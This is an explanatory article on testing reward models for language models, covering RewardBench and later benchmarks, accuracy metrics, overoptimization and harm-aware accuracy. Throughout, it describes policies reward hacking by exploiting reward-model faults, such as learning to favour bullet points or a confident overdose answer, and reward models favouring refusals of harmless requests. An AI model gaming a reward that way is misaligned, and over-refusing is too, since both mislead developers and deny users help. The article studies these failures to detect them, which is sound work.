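# Testing reward models for language models with small, non-redundant test sets

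## What a reward model is and how it is usually tested

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and scores the answer's quality. Developers of language models use the score as a stand-in for human judgement, since a language model in training produces far more answers than people could read. The language model that learns from the scores is called the policy. It can learn the reward model's faults, so developers test reward models before relying on them, usually on thousands of questions with answers already recorded as correct. Many of those questions add little to the test because every reward model gets them right, they repeat other questions, or the recorded answer is wrong.

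Such tests are meant to catch reward hacking, a problem older than chatbots. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts how researchers in translation and summarisation once rewarded their systems for sharing words with a reference text, and the systems learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. A separate line of work, begun in 2017 on games and robots, trained a model on human choices and used that model to provide the reward. This approach had reached text summarisation by 2020 and was later applied to chat assistants. Learned reward models are harder to exploit than word-overlap scores, but a policy can still learn to take advantage of accidental patterns in them.

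### From preference pairs to a score

Training a reward model starts with a human labeller, who sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. This gives a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, and both may be wrong.

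The developer then takes an existing language model and adds a small layer that turns its internal representation of the whole text into one number, r. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons connects those numbers to the labellers' choices:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model scores answer a at 2.0 and answer b at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a labeller would choose a about 82 times in 100. Training uses many thousands of such pairs and minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's choice. If the labeller chose a, the loss is 0.20, and training changes the model only a little. If the labeller chose b, which the model had given a probability of 0.18, the loss is 1.70. Training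 then pushes the two scores together about four and a half times as strongly as it would have pushed them apart had the labeller chosen a.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and this training does not make a 2.0 on one prompt comparable with a 2.0 on another. It is natural to test a reward model the way it was trained, by giving it two answers to the same prompt and checking which one it scores higher.

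### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over many batches of prompts. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to its starting version, because a policy that drifts far enough can produce answers for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

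In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. In Lambert's example, four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the developer keeps the first. Developers can also train the policy on the highest-scoring answers, which is called rejection sampling. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists selecting training data as a separate use of reward models. A scoring mistake in best-of-N selection yields one poor answer, but in reinforcement learning the same mistake trains the policy to produce more answers like the one that scored too high.

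The reward models described so far are scalar reward models, which take in text and output a number. A generative reward model is a language model that reads the prompt and the answers, writes a critique, and ends with a verdict or a grade. Some are ordinary chatbots prompted to judge, and others are specially trained for it. Zhilin Wang, a researcher at NVIDIA, compared the two types in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (2025). He wrote that scalar models are fast but give scores that nobody can interpret and that policies can sometimes hack, while generative models are more robust but very slow. He considered only scalar models fast enough for common use inside reinforcement learning. *RRC* (2026) has since described a way to build rewards for reinforcement learning from a generative model's rankings, with results that improve as the judge uses more computation. A test for reward models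 therefore has to work for both types, and both can be tested by having them compare two answers.

### Pairwise accuracy and the first RewardBench

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Random guessing gets 50%. A pair counts the same whether the chosen answer scores 0.01 higher or 5 higher.

Until 2024 developers mostly measured this on held-out portions of the data sets they trained on. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that human labellers disagree so often in those data sets that accuracy tops out between 60 and 70%. Zhilin Wang adds that overfitting to the matching training set was the surest way to score well. RewardBench, from the Allen Institute for AI, was the first public benchmark made for reward models. Its core has 2,985 pairs in four sections. The last column below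 shows the top-ranked open model in the 2024 paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B.

| Section | Pairs | Typical pair | Accuracy of ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | An answer from a strong chatbot against one from a weak chatbot | 96.9% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | An answer to the question against a polished answer to a slightly different one | 76.8% |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal of a dangerous request against compliance, and the reverse for harmless requests | 92.2% |
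| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code against code with a bug; a correct solution in mathematics against a wrong one | 97.3% |

The overall score averages the sections, with a fifth section of older test sets at half weight. Most of the pairs have a checkable reason for the label, such as a bug or a wrong fact, so the benchmark avoided much of the disagreement that had limited earlier benchmarks. The first paper scored more than 80 very different models on one scale. They ranged from 400 million to 70 billion parameters and included scalar reward models, prompted chatbots, and chat models whose own output probabilities can serve as an implicit reward. A public leaderboard followed, and developers competed on it. According to Zhilin Wang, the best score rose from 86% at the launch in March 2024 to over 95% that December.

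By then the benchmark had largely stopped separating the best models. Some of its subsets were easy from the start, and small reward models scored 100% on them in the first paper. Others were harder at first, but newer models came close to perfect scores on them. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a simple judge built on GPT-4o, a general chatbot model, scored more than 97% on every code subset. Each subset has 164 pairs, so a better judge could improve on at most five of them.

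Part of the rise also came from clues unrelated to quality. In the mathematics pairs, the correct solution put its final answer in one typographic format and the wrong solution used another, so a reward model could pick the winner without checking any mathematics. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, labelled some of the Chat Hard pairs, and this favoured reward models trained on its preferences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) cited these artefacts and the crowding of scores above 95% in *HelpSteer3-Preference* when they called RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the top models.

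Zhilin Wang, also the first author of that paper, went further in his June 2025 review. He thought that probably about 95% of the labels, at most, were correct, and concluded that pushing scores higher was likely to be counterproductive. Suppose 5% of the 2,985 labels are wrong, which is about 149 pairs. A flawless reward model would disagree with all of them and score 95%. A model that scores 97% disagrees with only about 90 labels, so it must agree with at least 59 wrong ones. A score above 95% is then evidence that the model has learned the benchmark's errors. The 5% figure is Wang's personal estimate, and he did not report a recount of the labels. If only 2% were wrong, there would still be a little room for real improvement above 95%.

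Newer, harder benchmarks again leave room for scores to improve. Models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on its predecessor. On *RM-Bench* (2024), a leading model of 2024 scored 70.1%, and 46.6% on the hard pairs.

### Three uses of a test

Whether a saturated benchmark is still useful depends on why someone is using it. People test reward models for three purposes and often don't distinguish between them.

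- **Ranking** reward models: deciding which of several candidates is better.
- **Certifying** one reward model: deciding whether it is good enough for a stated job.
- **Finding faults**: learning which kinds of answer a reward model scores wrongly, so that someone can repair it or guard against the error.

Educational testing has long distinguished ranking candidates from certifying them. A norm-referenced test, such as an IQ test, compares a candidate with a population, while a criterion-referenced test, such as a driving test, compares the candidate with a fixed standard. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) classes the usual AI benchmark as norm-referenced and argues for a shift towards fixed standards because AI systems do not form a stable population. It concedes that a fixed standard requires a much better understanding of the property being measured. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025)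 likewise treats comparing systems as the purpose of benchmarks. A model ranks first on a leaderboard by outscoring the other entrants, which does not show that it meets any fixed standard.

An invented example shows how far the purposes diverge. Four reward models, A to D, are tested on five questions. A 1 means that the model scored the better answer higher.

| | Q1: refusing to help build a bomb | Q2: bug in Python code | Q3: same bug in Java code | Q4: answer off the topic | Q5: child's dose of a painkiller | Total |
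|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rejected answer in Q5 recommends ten times the safe dose in a confident tone and a tidy layout, and all four models score it higher than the chosen answer. Q5 is useless for ranking the models, since removing it would not change their totals. But it is the most valuable of the five questions for finding faults, because a policy trained with any of these models could learn to recommend the overdose. Q1 is also useless for ranking, because it adds one point to every total. Yet anyone certifying a fifth model for a public chatbot would want to include Q1, and would reject the model if it failed that question, whatever its total.

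Similarly, two models in the 2024 RewardBench paper, Tülu 2 DPO 70B and StableLM 2 12B Chat, had nearly equal averages on the Safety section, 83.9% and 82.6%. One subset of that section has 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, where the right choice is the helpful answer. Tülu got 90.4% of them right and StableLM 56.8%, so StableLM favoured the refusal on 108 harmless requests. Someone ranking the models by their averages would call them about equal, even though the subset results suggest that a policy trained on StableLM's scores would refuse too much.

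A table like the one above, with reward models as rows and questions as columns, is called a response matrix. It helps show each question's discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates better reward models from worse ones. Q2 discriminates well because the two strongest models get it right and the two weakest get it wrong. Q1 and Q5 don't discriminate among these four models, but either could if a new model were added.

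Redundancy is the degree to which the result on one question can be predicted from the results on others. Q3's results repeat Q2's exactly, so Q3 takes as much computation to run but adds no information. It also distorts the total, because B beats C only by scoring twice for the same skill. Without Q3, the two tie at 2. RewardBench draws 164 code pairs in each of six programming languages from a single collection, so it probably has some overlap of this kind too. Four models are far too few to establish that two questions are redundant, because columns this short can match by chance.

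### What a test costs

Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. Careful projects buy several labels per pair. Wang and colleagues collected three to five independent judgements for each of their roughly 40,000 samples, from more than 6,400 annotators, and discarded samples on which annotators differed widely. At three to five labels per pair, a test of 3,000 pairs needs 9,000 to 15,000 human labels, which would cost between $9,000 and $150,000. An AI model could label the same pairs once for under $30. However, its errors tend to be systematic, as with the GPT-4 labels in Chat Hard, while human errors tend to be scattered.

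Each pair has two answers to score, so one pass over RewardBench's core set requires scoring 5,970 answers. A scalar model does this quickly, but a generative model takes longer because it has to write out its reasoning each time.

Labels are paid for once, but answers must be scored again in every run, and development involves many runs. A team that tries 20 training recipes and saves ten checkpoints (intermediate versions of the model) from each has 200 reward models to compare. That means scoring about 1.2 million answers on the full benchmark, or 40,000 on a test of 100 pairs. Either takes much less compute than training a policy with each candidate and examining the result, but Malik and colleagues found benchmark scores a weak guide to how reinforcement learning turns out. For everyday tuning, Lambert suggests a held-out test of 50 to 200 examples, small enough to run while the developer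 is still adjusting the training settings. At that size, a handful of pairs that are repeated, mislabelled or easy for every model can take up a good part of the test.

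## Deciding what the test score must predict

Removing redundant pairs makes a test shorter, but the short test can at best reproduce the long test's results. If the long test ranks reward models badly, the short one will too. So before removing any pairs, a designer has to decide what the score should predict and check whether the long test predicts it.

Most developers want the test score to predict downstream performance, meaning how good the policy is after they have trained or filtered it with the reward model. To study how well a benchmark does this, researchers record the scores of several reward models, use each one on the same policy, measure the quality of the result, and calculate the correlation between score and quality. A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and a Spearman correlation of 1 means that both measures rank the reward models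 in the same order. Training a policy with every reward model takes a lot of compute, so the reinforcement-learning results below rest on 7 to 17 reward models each, and correlations from so few points are rough.

### How closely accuracy tracks the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran a controlled version of this experiment. Nobody can query true human preferences at will, so they let one reward model play the part of the human. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Every model took a turn as the golden model, whose scores counted as the truth, while the other nine served as imperfect stand-ins for it. That gives 90 pairings. For each one, the researchers measured how often the stand-in agreed with the golden model on RewardBench's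 answer pairs. They then optimised the same starting policy against the stand-in and, separately, against the golden model, and compared the gains:

share of the gain kept = (G(stand-in) − G(start)) / (G(golden) − G(start))

Here G is the average golden score of the policy's answers. A value of 1 means that using the stand-in caused no loss, and a negative value means that the policy got worse.

Accuracy predicted this share moderately well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. But stand-ins with nearly the same accuracy led to policies of quite different quality. Under PPO, the most accurate stand-in did about as well as if it had always produced the second-best policy. These figures probably overstate how well accuracy predicts results for real candidates, because the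 ten models differed only in how many labels were wrong, whereas real candidates also differ in their training data and underlying language model.

Random errors alone would not produce such differences. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, that both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and that their variances are s² and n². An answer with score r then has an expected true reward of d × r, where d = s² / (s² + n²). Wen and colleagues worked out the link between d and accuracy numerically, but it also has a short closed form:

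d = cos²(π × (1 − accuracy))

At 75% accuracy d is 0.5, so half of an apparent gain is real, and at 90% accuracy about nine-tenths of it is. In this model, equally accurate reward models would produce equally good policies, and choosing answers with higher and higher scores would never lower the true reward. In the experiments, however, the true reward hardly fell with one golden model as best-of-N selection grew stronger, but fell noticeably with another for almost every proxy reward model, even at similar accuracy. The damaging errors must therefore be systematic and occur among the answers that optimisation favours.

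The choice of test questions also changed the correlation. Taking the answers from the policy itself was not consistently better than using RewardBench's mixture of sources, and the quality of the answers mattered more. Accuracy best predicted best-of-N results when the chosen answers were of middling quality and the rejected ones poor, and PPO results when the chosen answers were very good and the rejected ones middling. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO moves the policy further, so more of the answers the reward model scores are good. Testing on the same subject helped only for best-of-N. Accuracy on mathematics questions had a correlation of 0.61 with mathematics results under best-of-N, but 0.15 under PPO.

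### Filtering and training need different reward models

Two other benchmarks from 2024 were designed to be closer to actual use. For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected more than 18,000 preference pairs from 49 everyday scenarios, and added questions in which the reward model has to score one good answer above every answer in a list of worse ones. To check both formats, they had scalar reward models pick the best of five sampled answers on outside benchmarks of helpfulness and safety. The list questions generally predicted the resulting ranking of reward models better than the pairs did, and RewardBench predicted it poorly. The list questions had an advantage here because they are nearly the same task as picking the best of five answers. The team did not try reinforcement learning, which they considered too slow and unstable for this purpose.

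*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations. It compares 12 metrics in 12 domains with the votes of people who judged the trained policies. Human votes are a more convincing outcome than a score from another model. The policies were trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a policy from a fixed set of ranked answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this limits the finding to static data. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new answers and can discover ones that the reward model scores too high.

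Malik and colleagues tested filtering and reinforcement learning with the same benchmark, RewardBench 2. For filtering, they had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per prompt, on seven test sets that included mathematics, coding and factual recall. The benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They generated the answers with a fairly weak open model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger models got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less. The correlation may therefore not hold for a strong policy.

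For reinforcement learning, they trained the same Tulu model by PPO with 17 of the reward models, one per run. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations. The table groups the results by how the reward model was made.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
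| The same, but deliberately spoiled with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the top row span 19 points on the benchmark, yet the policies trained with them differ by just over one point. The three Llama-based models have the highest benchmark scores of all 17 and gave the best results in filtering, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model and the policy having different origins, and found the same pattern with RewardBench, RM-Bench and Preference Proxy Evaluations.

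These 17 results also show how much a correlation depends on which reward models a study includes. The Pearson correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 across all 17, 0.21 without the worst reward model, and −0.72 across the 14 that score above 49. A benchmark can therefore seem to predict training results well because the study included a few broken reward models that any test would have caught.

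Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good reinforcement learning but does not guarantee it. Their benchmark can therefore help certify reward models, by setting a pass mark that removes bad ones, but it is a poor guide for ranking those that pass. For PPO, they advise developers to copy the top-ranked reward model's training recipe within their own set-up rather than download the model itself.

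### Overoptimization as a yardstick

The result of a training run depends on the algorithm and its settings as well as on the reward model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for a target that depends less on those choices, and chose the degree of overoptimization. Overoptimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

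The researchers used MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, because a maths solution is either right or wrong. For each problem, they generated 1,024 solutions with a policy. They then selected the solution that the reward model scored highest from ever larger samples, and plotted the true quality of the selected solutions against a measure of how strong the selection was. They drew a second curve for selection by the true reward. The degree of overoptimization, γ, is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the second one. A γ of 0 means the reward model selects as well as the true reward does.

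Across 14 reward models and two policies, γ was closely related to best-of-64 results. It also accounted for more than 70% of the variation in PPO results (r², the squared Pearson correlation, was above 0.7). But measuring γ for one reward model requires scoring more than 500,000 answers. The researchers wanted a smaller test that predicts γ, so they built 16 versions of a test from the same problems, varying where the answers came from and how many the reward model had to compare. Six of these versions show the main effects. The results given here use a Mistral-based mathematics model as the policy.

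| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a human | One from an early GPT-4 without preference training | 0.032 |
| The human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from the same early GPT-4 | 0.179 |
| The human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.820 |
| The human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.214 |
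| The human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.915 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.943 |

The first row shows the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, and scores from it predict almost nothing. The human solutions average 219 tokens (word fragments) and the rewritten ones 407, so a reward model could tell human from machine by length alone. One small reward model scored 95.1% on this version but 20.2% after the researchers rewrote only the correct solutions. It also gave the worst best-of-64 results of all 14 models.

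Kim and colleagues conclude that the right and wrong answers should differ as little as possible except in correctness, and that each problem should involve several comparisons over a wide range of answers. They also conclude that the answers should come from many different models, because restyling one answer adds little variety. Malik and colleagues found another reason to use many models, which is that reward models slightly favour the answers of the language model they were built on. Judging by the table, the source of the answers seems to matter more than their number. Replacing the early GPT-4 with a random model raised r² from 0.179 to 0.820, and going from one wrong answer to three raised it only to 0.915. Kim's group had already reported in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) that scores on a test with one correct solution against many wrong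 ones correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly.

Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a test to predict γ as closely as possible. One version of the test had an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO results, while another version reached more than 0.83 for PPO results. They invoke Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The gap between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be chance, because they had PPO results for ten reward models with one policy and nine with the other, and all the trained policies solved between 25% and just over 30% of the problems. Still, they calculate γ from best-of-N selection, so a test that matched γ perfectly would leave out whatever best-of-N leaves out about training.

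The support is weaker outside mathematics. A test of the recommended kind predicted coding results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did, across nine reward models with best-of-16 selection. Its Spearman correlation with safety results was above 0.6, but r² was insignificant. RM-Bench's correlation with safety results was strongly negative.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasons, which a tester can also measure. Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B, a specialised judge, with Qwen3-14B, a general model from Alibaba. The two judges had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks: 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs.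 The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

The researchers attribute this to RRM-32B often reaching the right verdict for a bad reason. In one of their examples, a user is upset about a failed presentation. A judge correctly prefers the kind answer to the clinical one, but only because the kind answer has bullet points. A policy trained by that judge would learn to write bullet points. To measure how often judges reason badly, Lai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each label and then decide whether the judge's reasoning matched it. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasoning that did not match, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

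The fidelity score is the share of questions on which both the verdict and the reasoning are right. Its Pearson correlation with the quality of the trained policies was between 0.92 and 0.96 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

Much of that contrast seems to come from RRM-32B alone. The paper reports average policy results for six other judges. Correlations calculated from those results are 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 for accuracy on the three benchmarks and 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92 for the fidelity score, which is still ahead but by much less. The researchers also trained two of the six judges to do well on the fidelity score. The comparison of RRM-32B with Qwen3-14B is stronger evidence, because it shows that a pairwise test can miss a difference large enough to ruin a policy.

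### Why some ranking errors do no harm

Pairwise accuracy counts every error the same. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show mathematically why training does not. They study policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, in a simplified setting with one prompt. Each possible answer has an adjustable number called a logit, and raising it makes the answer more likely relative to the others. When the answers are unrelated to one another, training changes the logit of an answer at this rate:

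probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Answers that the policy rarely writes therefore hardly move, and only answers that score above the average get a push upwards.

Suppose the policy writes the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time, and each of 69 bad answers 1% of the time. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, respectively. The average reward is 0.01 + 0.24 − 0.69 = −0.44. Training with the true rewards raises the best answer's logit at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014. The mediocre answer's logit rises at 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37, which is 26 times as fast. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer becomes rarer at first. Later, when the policy writes the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer is then very rare and only 0.2 above average, so training nearly stops.

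Now suppose that the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1. The average drops to −0.98 and only the best answer's logit rises, so the error removes the trap. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this saves can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They sort errors by their effect as follows.

| The reward model's error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
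| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn the bad answer (reward hacking) |
| A bad answer gets a middling score, and the policy writes it more often than the best one | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Harmless |
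| A mediocre answer gets a low score, and the policy writes it more often than the best one | Can be helpful |

The proofs assume a much simpler model than a neural network, and exact calculations instead of the random samples used in real training. The guarantee about rare answers also weakens quickly with longer training, because an answer must then start out rarer for its score not to matter. A mediocre answer need not be a trap if it resembles the best one, because making one more likely then makes the other more likely too.

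Shang and colleagues showed the trap in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting rules, one of which it already followed much more often than the other. When they gave half the reward for each rule, the model could end up learning only the easier one, whereas it could learn both if they rewarded only answers that followed both. In some cases, however, half rewards worked where all-or-nothing rewards failed.

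### Harm-aware accuracy

The table of errors suggests a change to the way a test counts mistakes. Harm-aware accuracy forgives a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the average that the reward model gives to the policy's own answers to that prompt. In symbols, a question counts as correct when

highest rejected score < max(chosen score, policy's average score)

In the following invented example, two reward models score four preference pairs, and both give the policy's own answers an average reward of 1.0 on every prompt.

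| Pair | Model X: chosen | Model X: rejected | Model Y: chosen | Model Y: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Both models get pairs 1 and 2 right and pairs 3 and 4 wrong, so both have an accuracy of 50%. Model X gives the wrongly preferred answers scores of 0.8 and 0.6. Both scores are below 1.0, so training would still make the policy less likely to produce those answers, and X's harm-aware accuracy is 100%. Model Y gives them 1.7 and 1.4, so training would make the policy more likely to produce them, and Y's harm-aware accuracy is still 50%.

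A weakness of this measure is that it only removes errors from the count, so it is never lower than ordinary accuracy. If a test's rejected answers are much worse than what the policy writes, almost all of them will score below the policy's average, and every reward model will get close to 100%. The measure also doesn't penalize model X for scoring the good answers in pairs 3 and 4 far below average, although training with X would make those answers rarer.

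To test whether harm-aware accuracy predicts how much a policy improves, Shang and colleagues trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. They used RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute, and averaged three runs per combination. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, served as a proxy for the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher Spearman correlation with policy improvement than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually sacrificed less improvement. The results were similar with other prompts, another proxy, and a GPT model as the judge of the policies. A further variant that gave less weight to answers the policy rarely writes brought no consistent gain.

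Even so, none of the measures reached a correlation of 0.4 in the main experiment, and in some settings the correlation was negative. With 13 reward models, a Spearman correlation has to exceed roughly 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlations may be low partly because every accuracy measure ignores the size of the differences between scores. Earlier work from the same group, which Shang and colleagues summarise, found that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all of the policy's answers. Training can therefore be slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly.

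### Choosing the target by use

For best-of-N filtering, the score should predict the true quality of the answer that the reward model picks from the policy's own samples. A general benchmark is a reasonable first guide here, given the correlation of 0.87 over 113 reward models. A developer can also measure this quality directly with little effort, by sampling 16 answers per prompt, labeling them once, and reusing them for every candidate reward model. A short test is good enough if it leads to the same choice of reward models as this larger set.

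For reinforcement learning from a known starting policy, the score should predict how much that policy improves under the algorithm the developer plans to use. No benchmark score has done this reliably, so a short test should only narrow the choice of reward models. A developer can drop those with clearly poor accuracy and prefer those built on the policy's model family and trained on similar prompts. Harm-aware accuracy, with averages from the starting policy, can help rank the rest, but the averages go out of date when that policy changes. The developer should then use short training runs to choose among the last two or three. The test has succeeded if the best candidate is still among them.

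In a general audit, the tester does not know which policy the reward model will train. An error that does not harm one policy can harm another that writes the same answer more often, so the audit should count every error. The test score should predict the error rate for each kind of answer. Among the ten best reward models in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, the rankings by helpfulness and by harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57. Certifying a reward model therefore requires a separate pass mark for each category, and enough questions in each to tell a pass from a fail.

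## Choosing the question format and the number of questions

The number of questions a test needs depends partly on their format. The simplest format is the preference pair. Designers of newer benchmarks try to learn more from each prompt by adding wrong answers, including several equally good answers, or rewriting the same answers in different styles.

### One good answer against three bad ones

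RewardBench 2 has 1,865 questions in six subsets. In five of the subsets, each question is a prompt with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model has to score the good answer highest. Random guessing gets 25%, compared with 50% when there are only two answers. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished prompts that people typed into a chatbot, because Malik and colleagues wanted prompts that do not appear in the benchmarks for trained policies. The last column below shows results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average in their 2025 paper (84.1%).

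| Subset | Questions | What is wrong with the bad answers | Check on the labels | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often deep in the text | Agreement between two language models | 84.6% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A broken rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program for each rule | 66.3% |
| Math | 183 | A wrong result | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a check by hand | 77.6% |
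| Safety | 450 | Compliance with a request that calls for refusal | Grading by GPT-4o, then a check by hand | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | An answer to a slightly different prompt | A check of the method, not of each question | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers next to several right ones | A check by hand | 81.2% |

Some of the design choices are useful for smaller tests too. In the instruction-following subset, all four answers to a prompt come from the same language model. Otherwise a clumsy answer that follows the rule might be compared with an excellent one that breaks it, and nobody could say for certain which is better. For the factuality subset, the team compared errors that language models had made on their own with errors they had made on request. Reward models were worse at detecting the spontaneous errors, so a test made only of requested errors would probably be too easy.

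### How much the extra wrong answers gain

Suppose that two reward models rank 90% and 95% of pairs correctly. If their errors on the three bad answers are independent, they get 0.9³ = 72.9% and 0.95³ = 85.7% of the four-answer questions right. The gap between them grows from 5 points to almost 13. The number of questions needed to tell two models apart is proportional to

(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

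where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. This comes to 55 for the pairs and 19.4 for the four-answer questions, so the harder format needs about 2.8 times fewer questions. But each question has four answers to score instead of two, and the saving in scored answers is only about 1.4 times.

The errors cannot be fully independent, though. If they were, a model that scores answers at random would rank the good answer above all three bad ones 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time, but it actually does so 25% of the time. All three comparisons involve the same good answer, so a model that scores it too low is likely to get several of them wrong. The table shows how this changes the gain. The third row covers the case where every answer's score contains random noise of the same size, which gives the comparisons an underlying correlation of 0.5.

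| Format | Weaker model | Stronger model | Questions needed | Answers to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 90% | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Three bad answers, independent errors | 72.9% | 85.7% | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Three bad answers, equal noise in every score | 78.2% | 88.2% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Three bad answers, errors always together | 90% | 95% | 1 | 2 |

Questions with one good answer and three bad ones need half as many prompts as pairs to reach the same noise level, but the tester scores just as many answers. This format is worthwhile if prompts and verified good answers are the expensive part of the test. If the three bad answers share a fault that a model either always detects or always misses, the extra answers add no information. The bad answers should therefore have different faults, which fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that wrong answers should come from many different language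 models.

The format also accounts for part of the 20-point drop in scores from RewardBench to RewardBench 2. A reward model that gets 90% of pairs right would score between 73% and 78% in the two middle rows of the table, even though the individual comparisons are no harder.

### Several equally good answers

In both pairs and four-answer questions, one answer is meant to be best. But many prompts have several equally good answers, and a policy trained with a reward model that strongly prefers one of them can learn a pointless habit. Accuracy on pairs cannot reveal this fault, because no pair contains two equally good answers.

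The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 partly tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good answers. One of its prompts is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. For accuracy, every right answer must score above every wrong one. For margin, the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one must exceed the spread among the right answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the weights as 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for margin.

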